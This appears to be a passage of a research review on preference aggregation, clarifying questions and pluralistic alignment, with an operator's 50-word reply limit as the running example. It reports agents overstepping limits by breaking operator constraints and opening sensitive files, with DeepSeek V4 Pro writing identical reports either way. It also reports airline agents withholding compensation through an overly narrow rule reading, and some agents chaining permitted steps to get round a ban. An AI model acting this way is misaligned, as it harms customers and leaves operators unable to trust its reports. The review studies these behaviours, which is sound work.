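A simpler way to vary a model's output is to raise its temperature, which makes unlikely words more probable. But temperature works on one token at a time, so a few bad choices can ruin a whole reply. When the researchers asked for two-sentence stories about a doctor and a family member, the DPO-trained model kept giving the doctor the same name. At a temperature of 1.4 its stories varied more, but some turned into strings of non-words. Soft Preference Learning, which adjusts the probabilities of whole replies,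 produced varied stories with much less garbled text.

The researchers trained Mistral-7B-Instruct on HH-RLHF and collected 16 replies to each of 500 new prompts. They used three measures of variety (how far replies differed in meaning, content and the positions they took) and three measures of quality. The new method gave a better trade-off between variety and quality than DPO with temperature adjustments in all nine pairings of a variety measure with a quality measure. In six of them, it also beat every other sampling technique they tried.

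More variety eventually lowered quality, and the best results came from values of α between β and 1, where α = 1 matches the raters' proportions. Slocum and colleagues suggest that one reason may be random error in the ratings, which giving the majority extra weight helps correct. If 10% of raters overlook a wrong step in the reset procedure and prefer the faulty version, an assistant that matched the raters' proportions would send that version to about one customer in ten.

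In tests on mathematics problems, ordinary DPO did best on the easy and medium ones. On the hardest grade-school problems, with 128 attempts allowed, Soft Preference Learning beat it by 10% because its attempts used different methods. That gain depends on having many attempts, and a customer with a broken device gets only one reply.

Soft Preference Learning also reduced overconfidence. On two multiple-choice benchmarks, DPO made the model's confidence a worse guide to its accuracy than before preference training, while Soft Preference Learning made it a better one and kept accuracy about the same. These questions have correct answers, so the tests don't show whether the model's replies would match the proportions of raters who favor each reading.

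### When raters see only one turn

An assistant can also ask a clarifying question when a request is ambiguous. Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, suspect that the usual way of collecting ratings discourages this, because raters normally judge only the assistant's next turn. A clarifying question leaves the request unanswered, and raters can't see how much it would improve the eventual answer. A complete answer that assumes one interpretation can look more helpful, especially to raters who share that interpretation.

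Their alternative rates a question by what happens next:

1. For each request, the model proposes six clarifying questions and one direct answer.
2. Several simulated users, each with a different correct answer in mind, reply to each clarifying question.
3. The model answers each user in light of that reply.
4. A clarifying question's score is the share of users who end up with their expected answer. The direct answer's score is the share of users for whom it is already correct.
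5. The scores determine which candidate wins each comparison, and a tie between a question and the direct answer goes to the direct answer.

The model then trains on these comparisons with DPO. If a request has two interpretations, a direct answer to one of them scores 0.5, while a question that leads both users to the right answer scores 1.

This avoids the earlier problem, where a hedge couldn't win on votes because everyone ranked it second. A clarifying question can be everyone's first choice, because users who wanted different answers can each get their own after the second turn. However, each annotated answer gets one simulated user, so a rare interpretation counts as much as a common one.

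The researchers tested two-turn training on 1,960 factual questions, comparing it with training on scores from an ordinary reward model that learned from single-turn ratings. They measured F1, which combines the share of a model's answers that are correct with the share of the expected answers it finds. Overall, two-turn training scored 4.4 to 5.6 points higher, but the gains differed between clear and ambiguous questions.

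| Model | Clear questions: single-turn | Clear questions: two-turn | Ambiguous questions: single-turn | Ambiguous questions: two-turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 31.0 | 38.3 | 25.7 | 28.2 |
| Llama 3 8B | 36.2 | 42.9 | 26.7 | 31.7 |
| Gemma 7B | 33.9 | 40.7 | 25.7 | 28.6 |

The gains were larger on clear questions, which had no ambiguity to resolve. The researchers take this as evidence that clarifying questions can help a model find correct answers in general. The simulated users knew the answer, so they may also have helped too much. The researchers discarded replies that contained it, but other hints could have remained.

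All the models in the table asked a clarifying question every time. Versions that could choose whether to ask did so 56% to 61% of the time and weren't good at telling when they needed to. The Llama 2 version's decisions matched people's labels of clear and ambiguous questions 53.7% of the time, compared with 52.1% for asking at random at the same rate.

These models date from 2023 and 2024, and later experiments have focused more directly on when a model should ask for clarification. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, trained Qwen2.5-7B to answer questions about financial tables. After supervised training on example conversations, the model never asked for clarification. They then rewarded it for asking about ambiguous questions, and penalized it for not asking about ambiguous questions or for asking about clear ones. They also rewarded it according to how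 much the user's reply helped to predict the right answer. The model then asked about 87% of ambiguous questions and 26% of clear ones. Only about 16% of the dataset's questions are ambiguous, so roughly three in five of its requests for clarification would still be unnecessary.

Zhang, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely*, trained a larger model, Qwen3.5-27B, which distinguished vague requests from complete ones more cleanly. They took complete requests from real users, removed the stated aim or the details, and rewarded the model for questions that recovered the missing information. Before training, the model asked questions in response to 2% of these vague requests. After training, it did so for 88% to 91% of them and for 5% of complete requests.

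The skill transferred poorly to questions with several valid interpretations. The trained Qwen model asked for clarification on only 16% of them, and a Gemma model trained the same way asked on 34%. Noticing that a request for a laptop omits the budget seems to be a different skill from noticing that a complete sentence, such as "Keep every reply under 50 words", has two readings.

All three experiments also assume that the person answering the question knows what the request meant. The customer with the broken device can tell the assistant whether they want a long reply, but only the operator knows whether the limit allows one.

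### Raters with known preferences about length

Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues (2026), in *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging*, simulated 60 raters in three equal groups, so they didn't have to infer who disagreed with whom, as researchers usually must with real raters. One group preferred concise replies of 20 to 35 words, another technical replies of 40 to 60 words, and the third detailed replies of 60 to 90 words. Raters followed their group's preference 80% to 85% of the time and made 971 comparisons in all.

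A reward model trained on the pooled comparisons agreed with new raters' choices 46.9% of the time, slightly worse than a coin toss. The researchers then used a program to sort the raters into three clusters by the replies they preferred, and trained a separate reward model for each. Agreement rose to 67.9%, and the gap between the best-served and worst-served groups fell from 15.9 to 9.6 percentage points.

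No single ranking could match all the raters' choices. If these raters judged by length alone, a pooled model would do best to rank the medium reply first, since two of the three groups prefer it to the short reply and two prefer it to the long one. With raters this consistent and equal numbers of each kind of comparison, that ranking would match about 57% of choices. The pooled model matched fewer, perhaps because it had more weights to fit than training comparisons. But the separate models each had even less data and still did much better, so the conflict between groups probably caused most of the pooled model's low accuracy.

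Each group had 20 raters, so headcount alone can't explain why the pooled model served one group better, though Gopinadh and colleagues describe the result as a majority dominating minorities. Their remedy requires knowing which choices came from the same rater, and pooling the labels discards that information.

They didn't train an assistant, so their result doesn't show whether one would have settled on medium-length replies. The closest evidence is still Dumoulin and colleagues' sentence-length experiment, in which a model trained on two raters' conflicting choices wrote many medium-length sentences.

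*What Majority Labels Hide* (2026) compared ways of training classifiers to detect sexism in Arabic comments. Soft labels moved predictions toward the middle of the scale, which brought them closer to the raters' judgments on disputed comments but further from them on comments the raters agreed about. A classifier can express a 60/40 split among raters as a probability of 0.6, but an assistant has to write a reply, and a middling score for the 300-word reply doesn't make it write 200 words instead.

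### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to have trained assistants on splits between literal and purposive readings and then counted committed, hedged and midpoint responses. The closest is *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play* (Berant, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which trained a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model to choose between answering one interpretation, answering several and asking a question. The reward was the accuracy of the final answer, minus a penalty for each question and each word. The model learned to adjust its approach when the penalties changed, including to values it hadn't seen in training. These choices correspond fairly well to committing and hedging, but the reward came from a known correct answer, so there were no conflicting ratings to combine.

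A suitable experiment would start with several hundred operator instructions and, for each, a customer request for which the instruction's wording and purpose conflict. In half the cases the purposive reading should be the stricter one, as in the recipe-app example, so that a general preference for longer or more permissive replies can't be mistaken for a purposive reading. Requests on which the two readings agree would serve as controls. For each conflict, writers would prepare four replies: literal, purposive, hedged and midpoint. Each type should have the same number of replies because extra copies of one type can change which reply ranks first on pooled labels.

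Raters would compare the replies and score them from 1 to 5. In the first round, the experimenters would tell each rater which reading to apply, so that they could set the split at 50/50, 60/40 or 80/20. A second round with uninstructed raters would show how much the results depend on those artificial groups.

The same ratings would then be used to build training sets with majority labels, pooled labels, averaged ratings and one random vote per comparison. To avoid the problem in Ali and colleagues' comparison, every set should have the same number of examples. With five raters, that means repeating each majority label or random vote five times. The averaged ratings should be used to train a reward model directly, because DPO would use only the order of the averages and ignore the size of the gaps between them. Training on a set from raters who all apply the same reading would show how consistently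 the assistant can follow that reading.

The experiments should also vary the strength of optimization. If 60% of the population favors the purposive reply, a majority of five random raters will favor it 68% of the time. A model that generalizes across instructions would learn from a 68/32 split under majority labels and a 60/40 split under pooled labels. If β is 1 and the model being trained initially gives both replies equally often, the amplification formula preserves that difference. If β is 0.1, models trained with either method would give the purposive reply more than 98% of the time, so counting replies would hardly distinguish the two methods.

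After training, each assistant would write about 20 replies to each of 200 new instructions, and coders who didn't know how it had been trained would answer three questions about each reply:

- Does it obey the instruction's wording?
- Does it serve the instruction's purpose?
- Does it mention the other reading or offer what that reading would require?

A reply is a hedge if the answer to the third question is yes. Otherwise, it is literal if it meets only the first test and purposive if it meets only the second. A reply that fails both tests is a midpoint if it lies between the two readings, as a 200-word reply does, and a bad reply if it does not. With 200 instructions, a measured share of 60% would have a margin of error of about 7 percentage points.

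The coders should report results for each instruction as well as overall. An assistant that always follows the literal reading of half the instructions, and never of the others, would have the same overall average as one that picks a reading at random for every reply. An operator could test the first assistant on a particular instruction and plan around the result, but the second assistant's reading of that instruction would keep changing between replies.

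When raters split 60/40, the mathematical results predict that models trained on majority or pooled labels will give mostly purposive replies, while models trained on averaged ratings will mostly hedge if raters like the hedge enough. If pooled labels also produced many hedges, the most likely explanations would be that some raters ranked the hedge first or that the reward model had learned from other prompts to score hedges highly in general. The raters' rankings would show which explanation was right.

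## Observations of released models facing ambiguous instructions

Without an experiment that isolates the effect of combining ratings, the next best evidence is how released models behave. When a request has more than one reading, they usually pick one and answer it. They ask for clarification less often, and they seldom mention the other readings.

### Questions with a missing detail

Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026), in *Wrong with Confidence*, tested five open-weight models, meaning models that anyone can download: Gemma 3 27B, Gemma 4 31B, gpt-oss-120b, Qwen3-Next-80B and Nemotron 3 Super. They asked each model 142 factual questions twice, once in full and once without the detail that identifies the subject. A question about which tribe Geronimo led, for example, became "Of which tribe was this chief?" The models responded to the 710 incomplete questions as follows:

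- In 239 cases (33.7%), the model asked for the missing detail or declined to answer.
- In 27 cases (3.8%), it answered but stated an assumption or noted that context was missing.
- In 444 cases (62.5%), it answered as if the question were clear.

Only 27 of the 471 attempted answers (5.7%) mentioned the gap. The researchers found these by searching for particular phrases, so they may have missed a few. The attempted answers were wrong 52% of the time, compared with 39% for answers to the complete questions.

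Sadi and colleagues also counted hedges, which they defined as expressions of doubt such as "I think" or "might". These appeared in 27.3% of wrong answers to incomplete questions and 22.3% of wrong answers to complete ones, but the difference was not statistically significant. Such expressions signal that an answer may be wrong, but they don't accommodate or name a second reading, so they don't make a response hedged in the sense used so far.

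The test may understate how often these models ask or add caveats, because its system prompt (the instructions a model receives before the conversation) told them to answer "accurately and concisely". A missing subject is also easier to notice than a second reading of a complete sentence.

The two raters, both members of the research team, mistakenly marked many replies that only asked for the missing detail as incorrect. Both raters scored 19 of these replies, and both marked all of them incorrect. The team had to correct 247 labels. If a developer's raters made the same mistake, the model would learn that asking is an error.

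Other tests have found very different rates of asking. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) gave three models a tool for asking the user questions and ran each through 100 sessions of workplace tasks with information removed. GPT-5.2 asked at least once in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. On average, the first question came about halfway through the session, when the agent had already taken many actions.

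More reasoning doesn't seem to help. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, found that GPT-5.4-mini asked very few questions about ambiguous queries once its reasoning effort was set above "low". They suggest that the model uses the extra reasoning to improve its answer, not to decide whether to ask. They also point out that a question is worthwhile only if the expected improvement in the answer outweighs the trouble of reading and answering it, and that a user who can easily correct a wrong answer may prefer an immediate response. This reason for not asking is weaker for the 50-word limit, because the operator may never see the conversation and so may be unable to correct a misreading.

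Researchers also disagree about what counts as good behavior. In *ClarEval* (2026), a test of coding agents, the most common failure on single-turn requests was a silent assumption, such as taking "clean up" to mean deleting incomplete rows of data. *ClarEval* also treats a stated assumption, such as "I will assume the data is sorted", as a failure, whereas OpenAI's *Model Spec* recommends stating assumptions when the user's intent is unclear.

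### Agents that follow an operator's rules

*AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) is the closest test of standing instructions. It gave 48 computer tasks to five models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek V4 Pro, each running in four harnesses (the software that supplies a model with context and operates its tools). Each task had a complete version and six versions in which the goal, the context or the constraints were ambiguous or missing. The constraints included which files the agent could open, so they resemble an operator's rules.

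| What was unclear | Agent asked | Agent completed the task | Agent kept to the intended constraints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | 77.0% | 98.7% |
| Goal: ambiguous | 13.2% | 25.9% | 94.3% |
| Goal: missing | 31.8% | 13.8% | 92.5% |
| Context: ambiguous | 11.7% | 30.4% | 91.7% |
| Context: missing | 15.6% | 21.0% | 91.9% |
| Constraints: ambiguous | 5.8% | 72.3% | 46.6% |
| Constraints: missing | 4.9% | 77.5% | 4.7% |

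Agents seldom asked about ambiguous constraints. They completed tasks with such constraints almost as often as tasks with full instructions, but broke the intended constraints in more than half the runs. Agents probably ask less about unclear constraints than about unclear goals because they can finish a task without resolving a constraint, but need a goal to decide what to produce. The 50-word limit is a constraint of this kind, since the assistant can write a fluent reply on either reading.

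Huang and colleagues judged every run against the rule the task's author had in mind, so an agent that followed a different but defensible reading counted as breaking it. The 46.6% is therefore only an approximate measure of obedience. An operator might not notice when an agent departs from the intended rule, whether it disobeyed or read the rule differently. In one task, DeepSeek V4 Pro wrote identical reports in all 12 runs that the researchers compared, although it had opened sensitive files in some of them.

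*Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation* (Cao, 2026) examined cases in which a written policy supports more than one action. GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3 played customer-service agents for an airline. The policy told them to offer compensation for a delay "after confirming facts and changing or cancelling" the booking. The agents consistently treated a change or cancellation as a precondition and withheld compensation from customers who had made neither. The benchmark's answer key was based on the more lenient reading, so the agents passed only 1 of 24 runs on the two affected tasks.

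An operator can easily write a rule that is narrower than they intended. *PolicyBank* (2026) gives the example of an airline that offers $50 "if a flight is delayed and the customer requests a modification". The airline meant to compensate everyone affected by the delay, but an agent that applies the rule literally will refuse a customer who only reports the delay.

Cao's agents were less consistent about another rule. The airline didn't let basic economy passengers change flights, but it let them upgrade their cabin, and passengers in other cabins could change flights. The policy didn't specify whether a customer could upgrade first and then change the flight. Read literally, it permitted each step, but the two together got around the ban. Agents tried this in some runs and refused in others. When the benchmark's maintainers revised it, they were also inconsistent, allowing the workaround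 in one task and prohibiting it in another.

*DRIP-R* (Borkakoty, Pohl and colleagues, 2026) found even more variation using Amazon's return policy, which requires some items to be in "unused condition" without specifying what that means for each product. GPT-5, GPT-4.1, gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3.6-35B each handled 400 simulated return requests. All four reached the same outcome in 4.2% of cases and four different outcomes in 13.3%. The same model also often changed its decision when the researchers repeated a sample of cases. Two runs agreed 69.5% of the time for GPT-4.1 but only 28.6% for gpt-oss-120b.

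This doesn't necessarily conflict with the prediction that strong optimization makes an assistant give one reply almost every time, because that prediction concerned a choice between two replies to a fixed prompt. Here, each conversation could take a different course and end in any of seven ways. These included a partial refund, which resembles a midpoint, and escalation to a person, which is closer to asking. The agreement rates don't show how often agents chose each of these.

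### How AI judges score hedges and questions

Developers use language models to judge responses when comparing finished models and producing training data. Zhang and colleagues tested how such a judge scores responses to underspecified prompts from CocoNot, a dataset of requests that a model shouldn't simply carry out as written. The judge gave an average of 8.48 out of 10 to responses that covered several interpretations and 6.94 to responses that asked for clarification.

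They found a similar pattern among the divisive prompts they had picked from WildBench. For six of the underspecified prompts, one of the models asked for clarification instead of answering, and the judge preferred the competing response in five. That is weak evidence by itself, since a judge choosing at random would reject the clarifying question at least five times out of six about 11% of the time.

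The judge, like human raters who see a single turn, can't credit a question for the answer it leads to, whereas a response that covers two interpretations already contains something useful for either user. Training on such scores will push the assistant toward hedging and away from asking, unlike two-turn preference training. If the developer used the raw scores as rewards, a gap of 1.54 points would multiply the odds of hedging over asking by about 4.7 with a penalty weight of 1, and by about 22 with a weight of 0.5.

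Scoring responses out of 10 can also favor hedges, because a hedge can get the highest average score even if it is nobody's first choice. However, Zhang and colleagues didn't score committed responses in the CocoNot test, so the test doesn't show that judges prefer hedging to commitment.

In direct comparisons, AI judges seem to readily reward responses that commit to one reading of an instruction. On MultiPref, the judge picked a winner in 73.8% of the pairs that had divided human raters and in 73.1% of those where raters agreed on a preference. On HelpSteer2, the figures were 57.3% and 64.6%. Different AI judges may also interpret the same instruction differently, so the choice of judge can affect which reading wins.

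The models in *Wrong with Confidence* rarely mentioned an alternative reading, which is odd if judges do favor answers that cover several readings. Either this preference had little influence on the models' training, or something else outweighed it, such as the request for a concise answer.

### What hedges do for users

*Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) studies a puzzle that a person and an AI model solve together. The person sees the target pattern and says which piece to place, but only the AI can see the pieces. If the person asks for the pink spiral piece and two pieces fit that description, the AI has to guess or ask which one the person means.

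The models usually guessed. GPT-4.1 asked for clarification on 3.5% of instructions, GPT-5.5 on 6.2% and GPT-5 on 16.7%, and each model expressed doubt less than 1% of the time. Making the instructions vaguer led the models to report more uncertainty about which piece the person meant. Adding similar-looking pieces to the board raised errors from 19% to 50% but hardly changed the reported uncertainty. Often the model became confident in one of the look-alikes instead. Models may therefore sometimes guess without saying so because they barely consider the alternative, rather than because they have learned not to mention it.

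To find out whether expressing doubt would help, the researchers recruited 210 adults in the United Kingdom through Prolific, an online research platform. Participants read recorded exchanges and decided whether to accept the AI's latest move. The AI had chosen the right piece only about 36% of the time. Each participant saw one of five versions:

| What participants saw | Accepted right moves | Accepted wrong moves |
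|---|---|---|
| The AI's original message | 79% | 78% |
| The message plus an exact description of the piece | 79% | 57% |
| The description plus hedges placed only on wrong moves | 74% | 36% |
| The description plus hedges placed where the AI reported high uncertainty | 60% | 50% |
| The original message and a view of the board | 65% | 30% |

Participants who saw only the original message could not tell right moves from wrong ones. Describing the piece helped, and adding well-placed hedges helped more, almost as much as showing them the board. But the researchers used the correct answers to decide where to place those hedges, and a released model doesn't have them.

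Hedges based on the AI's own uncertainty were much less useful. They appeared on 42 moves, 13 of which were right. Acceptance of those 13 fell from 87% to 49%, though 13 moves are too few to measure the effect precisely. Participants also accepted slightly more of the wrong moves that had no hedge (62%, up from 56%), perhaps because they took the lack of a warning as reassurance.

These participants knew which piece the person wanted, so they could treat a hedge as a cue to check the AI's choice. A customer who sees the AI hedge about an operator's rule can't check its interpretation, because only the operator knows what the rule meant.

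### Why behavior doesn't reveal its cause

The mathematics predicts roughly this silent commitment for majority or pooled labels under strong optimization, but several other parts of training could also produce it. Developers usually train a model on example conversations before they use any ratings, and those examples may answer every request directly. Li and colleagues report that models trained this way, called instruction-tuned models, often commit to one interpretation instead of asking. Developers may also give a model written principles that favor a reasonable guess. Sadi and colleagues cite an argument that accuracy tests encourage guessing because declining to answer receives no credit, but they note that their own study doesn't show why models behave as they do.

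Instructions added after training also change behavior. *They Infer What You Meant* (2026) measured how often a model respected what the writer of a message wanted from it. With an explicit system prompt, the model did so 93% of the time. A vaguer prompt to "consider what this person is looking for" lowered the rate from 65% to 45%. Borkakoty and colleagues found that agents told to be direct refused returns more often than agents told to be very helpful. Li and colleagues had less success with prompts alone, which made models either ask about every query or ask questions too vague to be useful.

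In *AM-Bench*, the harness made a large difference to how often agents asked for clarification. They asked in 26.6% of runs with unclear instructions in the NullClaw harness, compared with 8.5% to 10.7% in the other three. The same five models ran in all four harnesses, so their training can't explain the gap.

Outsiders can rarely tell whether a model's reply comes from its training or its system prompt. According to *Prompt Governance?* (2026), most providers keep their system prompts confidential and can change them at short notice. *Who Controls the Conversation?* (2026) adds that a system prompt works only within limits set by training, so even a published prompt wouldn't show which of the two caused a reply.

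Developers seldom publish how they combined the ratings behind a particular model. Even the research datasets MultiPref and HelpSteer2 originally came with only the combined labels, and Zhang and colleagues needed the creators' help to release the individual ones. Knowing the combining rule wouldn't by itself explain why two companies' models behave differently, because the models also differ in their data, principles and strength of optimization. A developer that kept its individual ratings could measure the rule's effect on its own model by training a second version that differs only in how the ratings are combined.

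## Pluralistic modeling: covering, steering to or sampling the readings

Majority labels, pooled labels and averaged ratings all merge the raters' readings into a single training signal. Pluralistic modeling instead tries to train or design a model so that several legitimate views stay available. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) defined three forms of it, and much of the later research uses its terms.

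An Overton-pluralistic model presents the whole range of reasonable answers. The name comes from the Overton window, a political science term for the range of ideas the public considers acceptable at a given time. A developer could estimate the range of reasonable readings of the 50-word limit by surveying people about what it requires, grouping their answers and keeping every reading with enough support. If 60% chose the purposive reading and 40% the literal one, both would easily qualify.

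A steerably pluralistic model adopts whichever view someone selects. A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer as often as a chosen population would.

| Form of pluralism | What the assistant does with the 50-word limit | What the developer needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| Overton (covering) | Serves or names both readings in one reply | Which readings are reasonable |
| Steerable (steering) | Gives the literal reply for one operator and the purposive reply for another | Which reading each operator wants |
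| Distributional (sampling) | Gives 60% of customers the purposive reply and 40% the literal one | What share of the population holds each reading |

Researchers have tested covering much less than steering or sampling. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, surveyed work published up to October 2026 and classified 29 papers by the form of pluralism they tested and whose views they used as the standard. Some papers fell under several headings, making 38 entries: 18 for sampling, 16 for steering and 4 for covering. The survey deals with opinions and values, so the best evidence on ambiguous requests comes from a separate line of research.

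### Covering the readings

Saparina and Lapata (2025), in *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests*, trained a model to list the possible interpretations of a request and give an answer for each. Suppose someone asks a database for horror films and thrillers with a $20 million budget. The budget could apply to both genres or only to the thrillers. The model should state each interpretation and write the matching database query, giving at most five pairs.

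The training data needs only a set of valid answers for each request. Saparina and Lapata point out that these sets arise naturally when annotators disagree. Majority voting would drop the minority's literal reply from the data, but here the model has to produce it as a second answer.

The reward depends on how many valid answers the request has:

- With several valid answers, the reward is recall, the share of the valid answers that the model found.
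- With one valid answer, the reward is precision, the share of the model's answers that were correct.

A program pairs each of the model's answers with at most one valid answer, so repeating an answer earns nothing extra. If there are two valid answers, finding one earns 0.5 and finding both earns 1, whether the annotators split 60/40 or 95/5. This protects minority answers, but it also lets one careless annotator add a wrong answer to the list of valid ones.

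Saparina and Lapata trained Qwen3 4B, a small open model, separately on two datasets. Abg-CoQA contains questions about a passage, such as "What is his name?" when the passage mentions a husband and a son. Ambrosia contains requests for database queries, which a program can check by running them. The table shows the results on ambiguous requests. Full coverage is the share of requests for which the model found every valid answer.

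| Model and method | Abg-CoQA: recall | Abg-CoQA: full coverage | Ambrosia: recall | Ambrosia: full coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B, prompt only | 62.3% | 45.5% | 22.5% | 3.8% |
| Qwen3 235B, prompt only | 63.1% | 45.5% | 46.2% | 18.3% |
| GPT-5.4 at high effort, prompt only | – | – | 50.3% | 16.0% |
| Qwen3 4B, trained on example answers | 48.1% | 20.3% | 68.5% | 58.8% |
| Qwen3 4B, trained with the recall and precision rewards | 78.1% | 61.0% | 82.4% | 74.1% |

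The test sets have only 123 and 131 ambiguous requests, so each coverage figure has a margin of error of about 8 points, but the differences are much larger. Size and extra reasoning didn't make up for the missing training. The small trained model found all the valid queries for a request more than four times as often as GPT-5.4 did.

It was also tested on AmbiQT, a benchmark built on real databases that it had never trained on. It reached 49.1% full coverage there, compared with 9.1% for the model trained on example answers. Three people checked 172 of its interpretation-answer pairs from the two main datasets and judged that the interpretation fitted the answer about 91% of the time.

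The model did worse at recognizing clear requests. Abg-CoQA's clear questions have one answer each. The model included that answer 90.9% of the time, but only 40.7% of the answers it listed were correct, which means it gave roughly two answers per question.

The reward and the mix of training data probably explain this. Suppose the model can't tell whether a question has one valid answer or two. A single answer earns 1 on a clear question and 0.5 on an ambiguous one, while two answers earn 0.5 on a clear question and 1 on an ambiguous one. Giving two answers therefore earns a higher average reward when more than half of the training questions are ambiguous. Only 11% of Abg-CoQA's training questions are ambiguous, but Saparina and Lapata repeated those questions until they made up three-quarters of the data. Without the repetition, full coverage fell to 15.5%.

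Saparina and Lapata argue that for safety-sensitive requests, giving too many interpretations is better than silently choosing the wrong one. This is less clear for everyday customer support. If competing interpretations affect about 8% of requests, as in MultiPref, a model that tends to give extra interpretations would mostly be offering alternatives that nobody needed.

### Covering two readings in under 50 words

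A reply that covers two readings lets each reader find their own in it, which a vague hedge does not. Compare two possible replies to the customer with the broken device:

- "Resetting can take a few steps, and the details may depend on your situation."
- "This reset has nine steps. Start by holding the power button for ten seconds, until the light blinks. I keep messages short here, so I can send the other eight steps one at a time, or all together if you prefer."

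Both replies are under 50 words, but the first is useless on either reading. The second starts the procedure and tells the customer how to get the rest. It leans toward the purposive reading, though, because it lets the customer waive the operator's rule.

Wu and Bodhwani propose two measures that distinguish replies that cover people's views from replies that only appear to. Coverage is the share of the views people hold that appear in the reply, and validity is the share of the views in the reply that people hold. If people hold two readings of an instruction, a vague reply that names neither has zero coverage. A reply that names both and adds three that nobody holds has full coverage but only 40% validity.

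Telling a model to be pluralistic can produce another kind of padding. *Modular Pluralism* (2024) found that prompts asking for diverse perspectives often led to stock replies built on "On one hand" and "on the other". It instead had six small models, trained on news and social media with different political leanings, comment on each question, and a larger model summarize their comments. This raised the coverage of relevant values by 68.5% on average. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) trains a single small model to cover several viewpoints by itself.

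Both projects assume there is room for a long answer. Sorensen and colleagues list this as a limitation of covering, and it matters a great deal when the ambiguous instruction is itself a length limit. A reply can include two database queries and let users take the one they wanted, but a length limit applies to the whole message, including any list of readings. A message that gives a short version for literal readers and then all nine steps for purposive readers breaks the limit as badly as the purposive reply does.

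Berant and colleagues, who trained a model to choose between guessing, covering and asking, state the trade-off exactly. If covering raises expected accuracy by δ points, adds m words and costs β points per word, it is worthwhile when

β × m < δ

Suppose a question has two equally likely interpretations. A guess is right half the time, so answering both raises expected accuracy from 50 points to 100. If the second answer adds 20 words, covering both interpretations improves the net score as long as the length penalty is below 2.5 points per word. If it adds 250 words, the penalty must be below 0.2 points per word.

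In the 50-word case, the raters disagree about β itself. A literal reader thinks every word after the fiftieth deserves a heavy penalty, while a purposive reader thinks the extra words deserve almost no penalty. Someone has to set β before the assistant can work out whether covering the readings is worthwhile, and setting it largely decides between them.

Covering both readings in full therefore makes more sense when the reader is the operator. An operator testing the assistant before launch could compare the literal and purposive replies and pick one without keeping a customer waiting. The assistant should then follow that choice.

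### Steering to the operator's reading

The case for steering starts with the problem that combined ratings serve some people badly. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (Gârbacea, 2026) argues that standard training produces a model for an "average user" who doesn't exist. In its example, 60% of raters prefer direct answers and 40% prefer nuanced caveats, and the trained model gives direct answers.

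That model would suit the 60% very well, so the example shows the majority winning rather than a midpoint that matches no real user. A midpoint results only under some combining rules and some patterns of dissatisfaction. The 40% lose out in both cases, and a model that could serve each group separately would be better for them and no worse for anyone else.

An operator can steer an assistant by stating the intended reading, for example by adding "This limit is strict because the chat window cuts off longer replies." Weller and Barkett (2026), in *Whose Alignment?*, tested how well models adopt an organization's policy when they receive it in words. They used regression on 1,000 European Court of Human Rights decisions about the right to a fair trial to estimate how much weight the court gave to each of 45 case features. They did the same for ten language models' decisions, then measured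 how similar the weights were on a scale from −1 (opposed) through 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical).

Without guidance, the models' similarity scores ranged from −0.21 to 0.84. Weller and Barkett then told the models which features the court had treated as strong, moderate or weak indicators. Similarity rose for eight of the ten models. GPT-5.4-nano rose from −0.21 to about 0.70, and Claude Haiku 4.5 from −0.06 to about 0.63.

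The same approach barely worked for a set of consumer credit decisions. Five models started between −0.25 and 0.06, and none got above 0.21 after receiving the policy. This was partly because the historical decisions gave weight to applicants' sex and foreign-worker status, which the models resisted doing. A word limit shouldn't provoke such resistance, but an operator still can't assume that an assistant has adopted a policy just because it is in the instructions.

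An alternative is to infer the operator's reading from a few choices. Freedman (2026), in *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment*, describes a method built on personalized reward models:

1. The developer collects comparisons from many raters and keeps a record of who made each one.
2. From these, the developer trains a small set of scoring functions, called reward bases, and a set of weights for each rater. A rater's own reward model is the weighted sum of the bases.
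3. For a new person, the developer leaves the bases unchanged and fits only the weights. Freedman cites a result by Shenfeld and colleagues (2025) that ten comparisons can be enough.

A simple version shows how this would work for the 50-word limit. Suppose there are two bases, one literal and one purposive, which score replies as the two groups of raters did earlier: 5 for their own reading, 4 for the hedge and 1 for the other reading. If an operator's weight on the literal base is w and the rest goes to the purposive base, the scores are:

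- literal reply: 1 + 4w
- purposive reply: 5 − 4w
- hedge: 4

The literal reply scores highest if w is above 0.75, the purposive reply if w is below 0.25, and the hedge in between. For an operator who has made no choices yet, the developer could start from the raters' average of 0.4, which produces the hedge. As the operator makes choices, the weight would move toward 0 or 1, and the assistant would switch from the hedge to the purposive or literal reply.

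Real bases may not match the two readings so neatly. Freedman notes that they aren't inherently interpretable, and a small set will tend to capture whatever divides raters most often, which in ordinary preference data is probably length and formatting. If no base distinguishes following an instruction's words from serving its purpose, no choice of weights can express the difference. A developer who wanted to steer between the readings would need training comparisons in which the two readings favor different responses.

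Freedman also uses the personalized models as a jury. The assistant drafts several replies, each juror's model ranks them, and a voting rule picks the winner. The demonstration uses instant-runoff voting, which repeatedly eliminates the reply with the fewest first choices. Near-duplicates don't affect the result, so the two inferior copies that made the literal reply win under pooled labels would not change the winner here. Voting makes the combining rule visible and easy to change, but a jury split 60/40 between the purposive and literal readings still returns the purposive reply every time. So far, Freedman has tested the system only with simulated jurors, whose values represent the 16th, 20th and 21st centuries.

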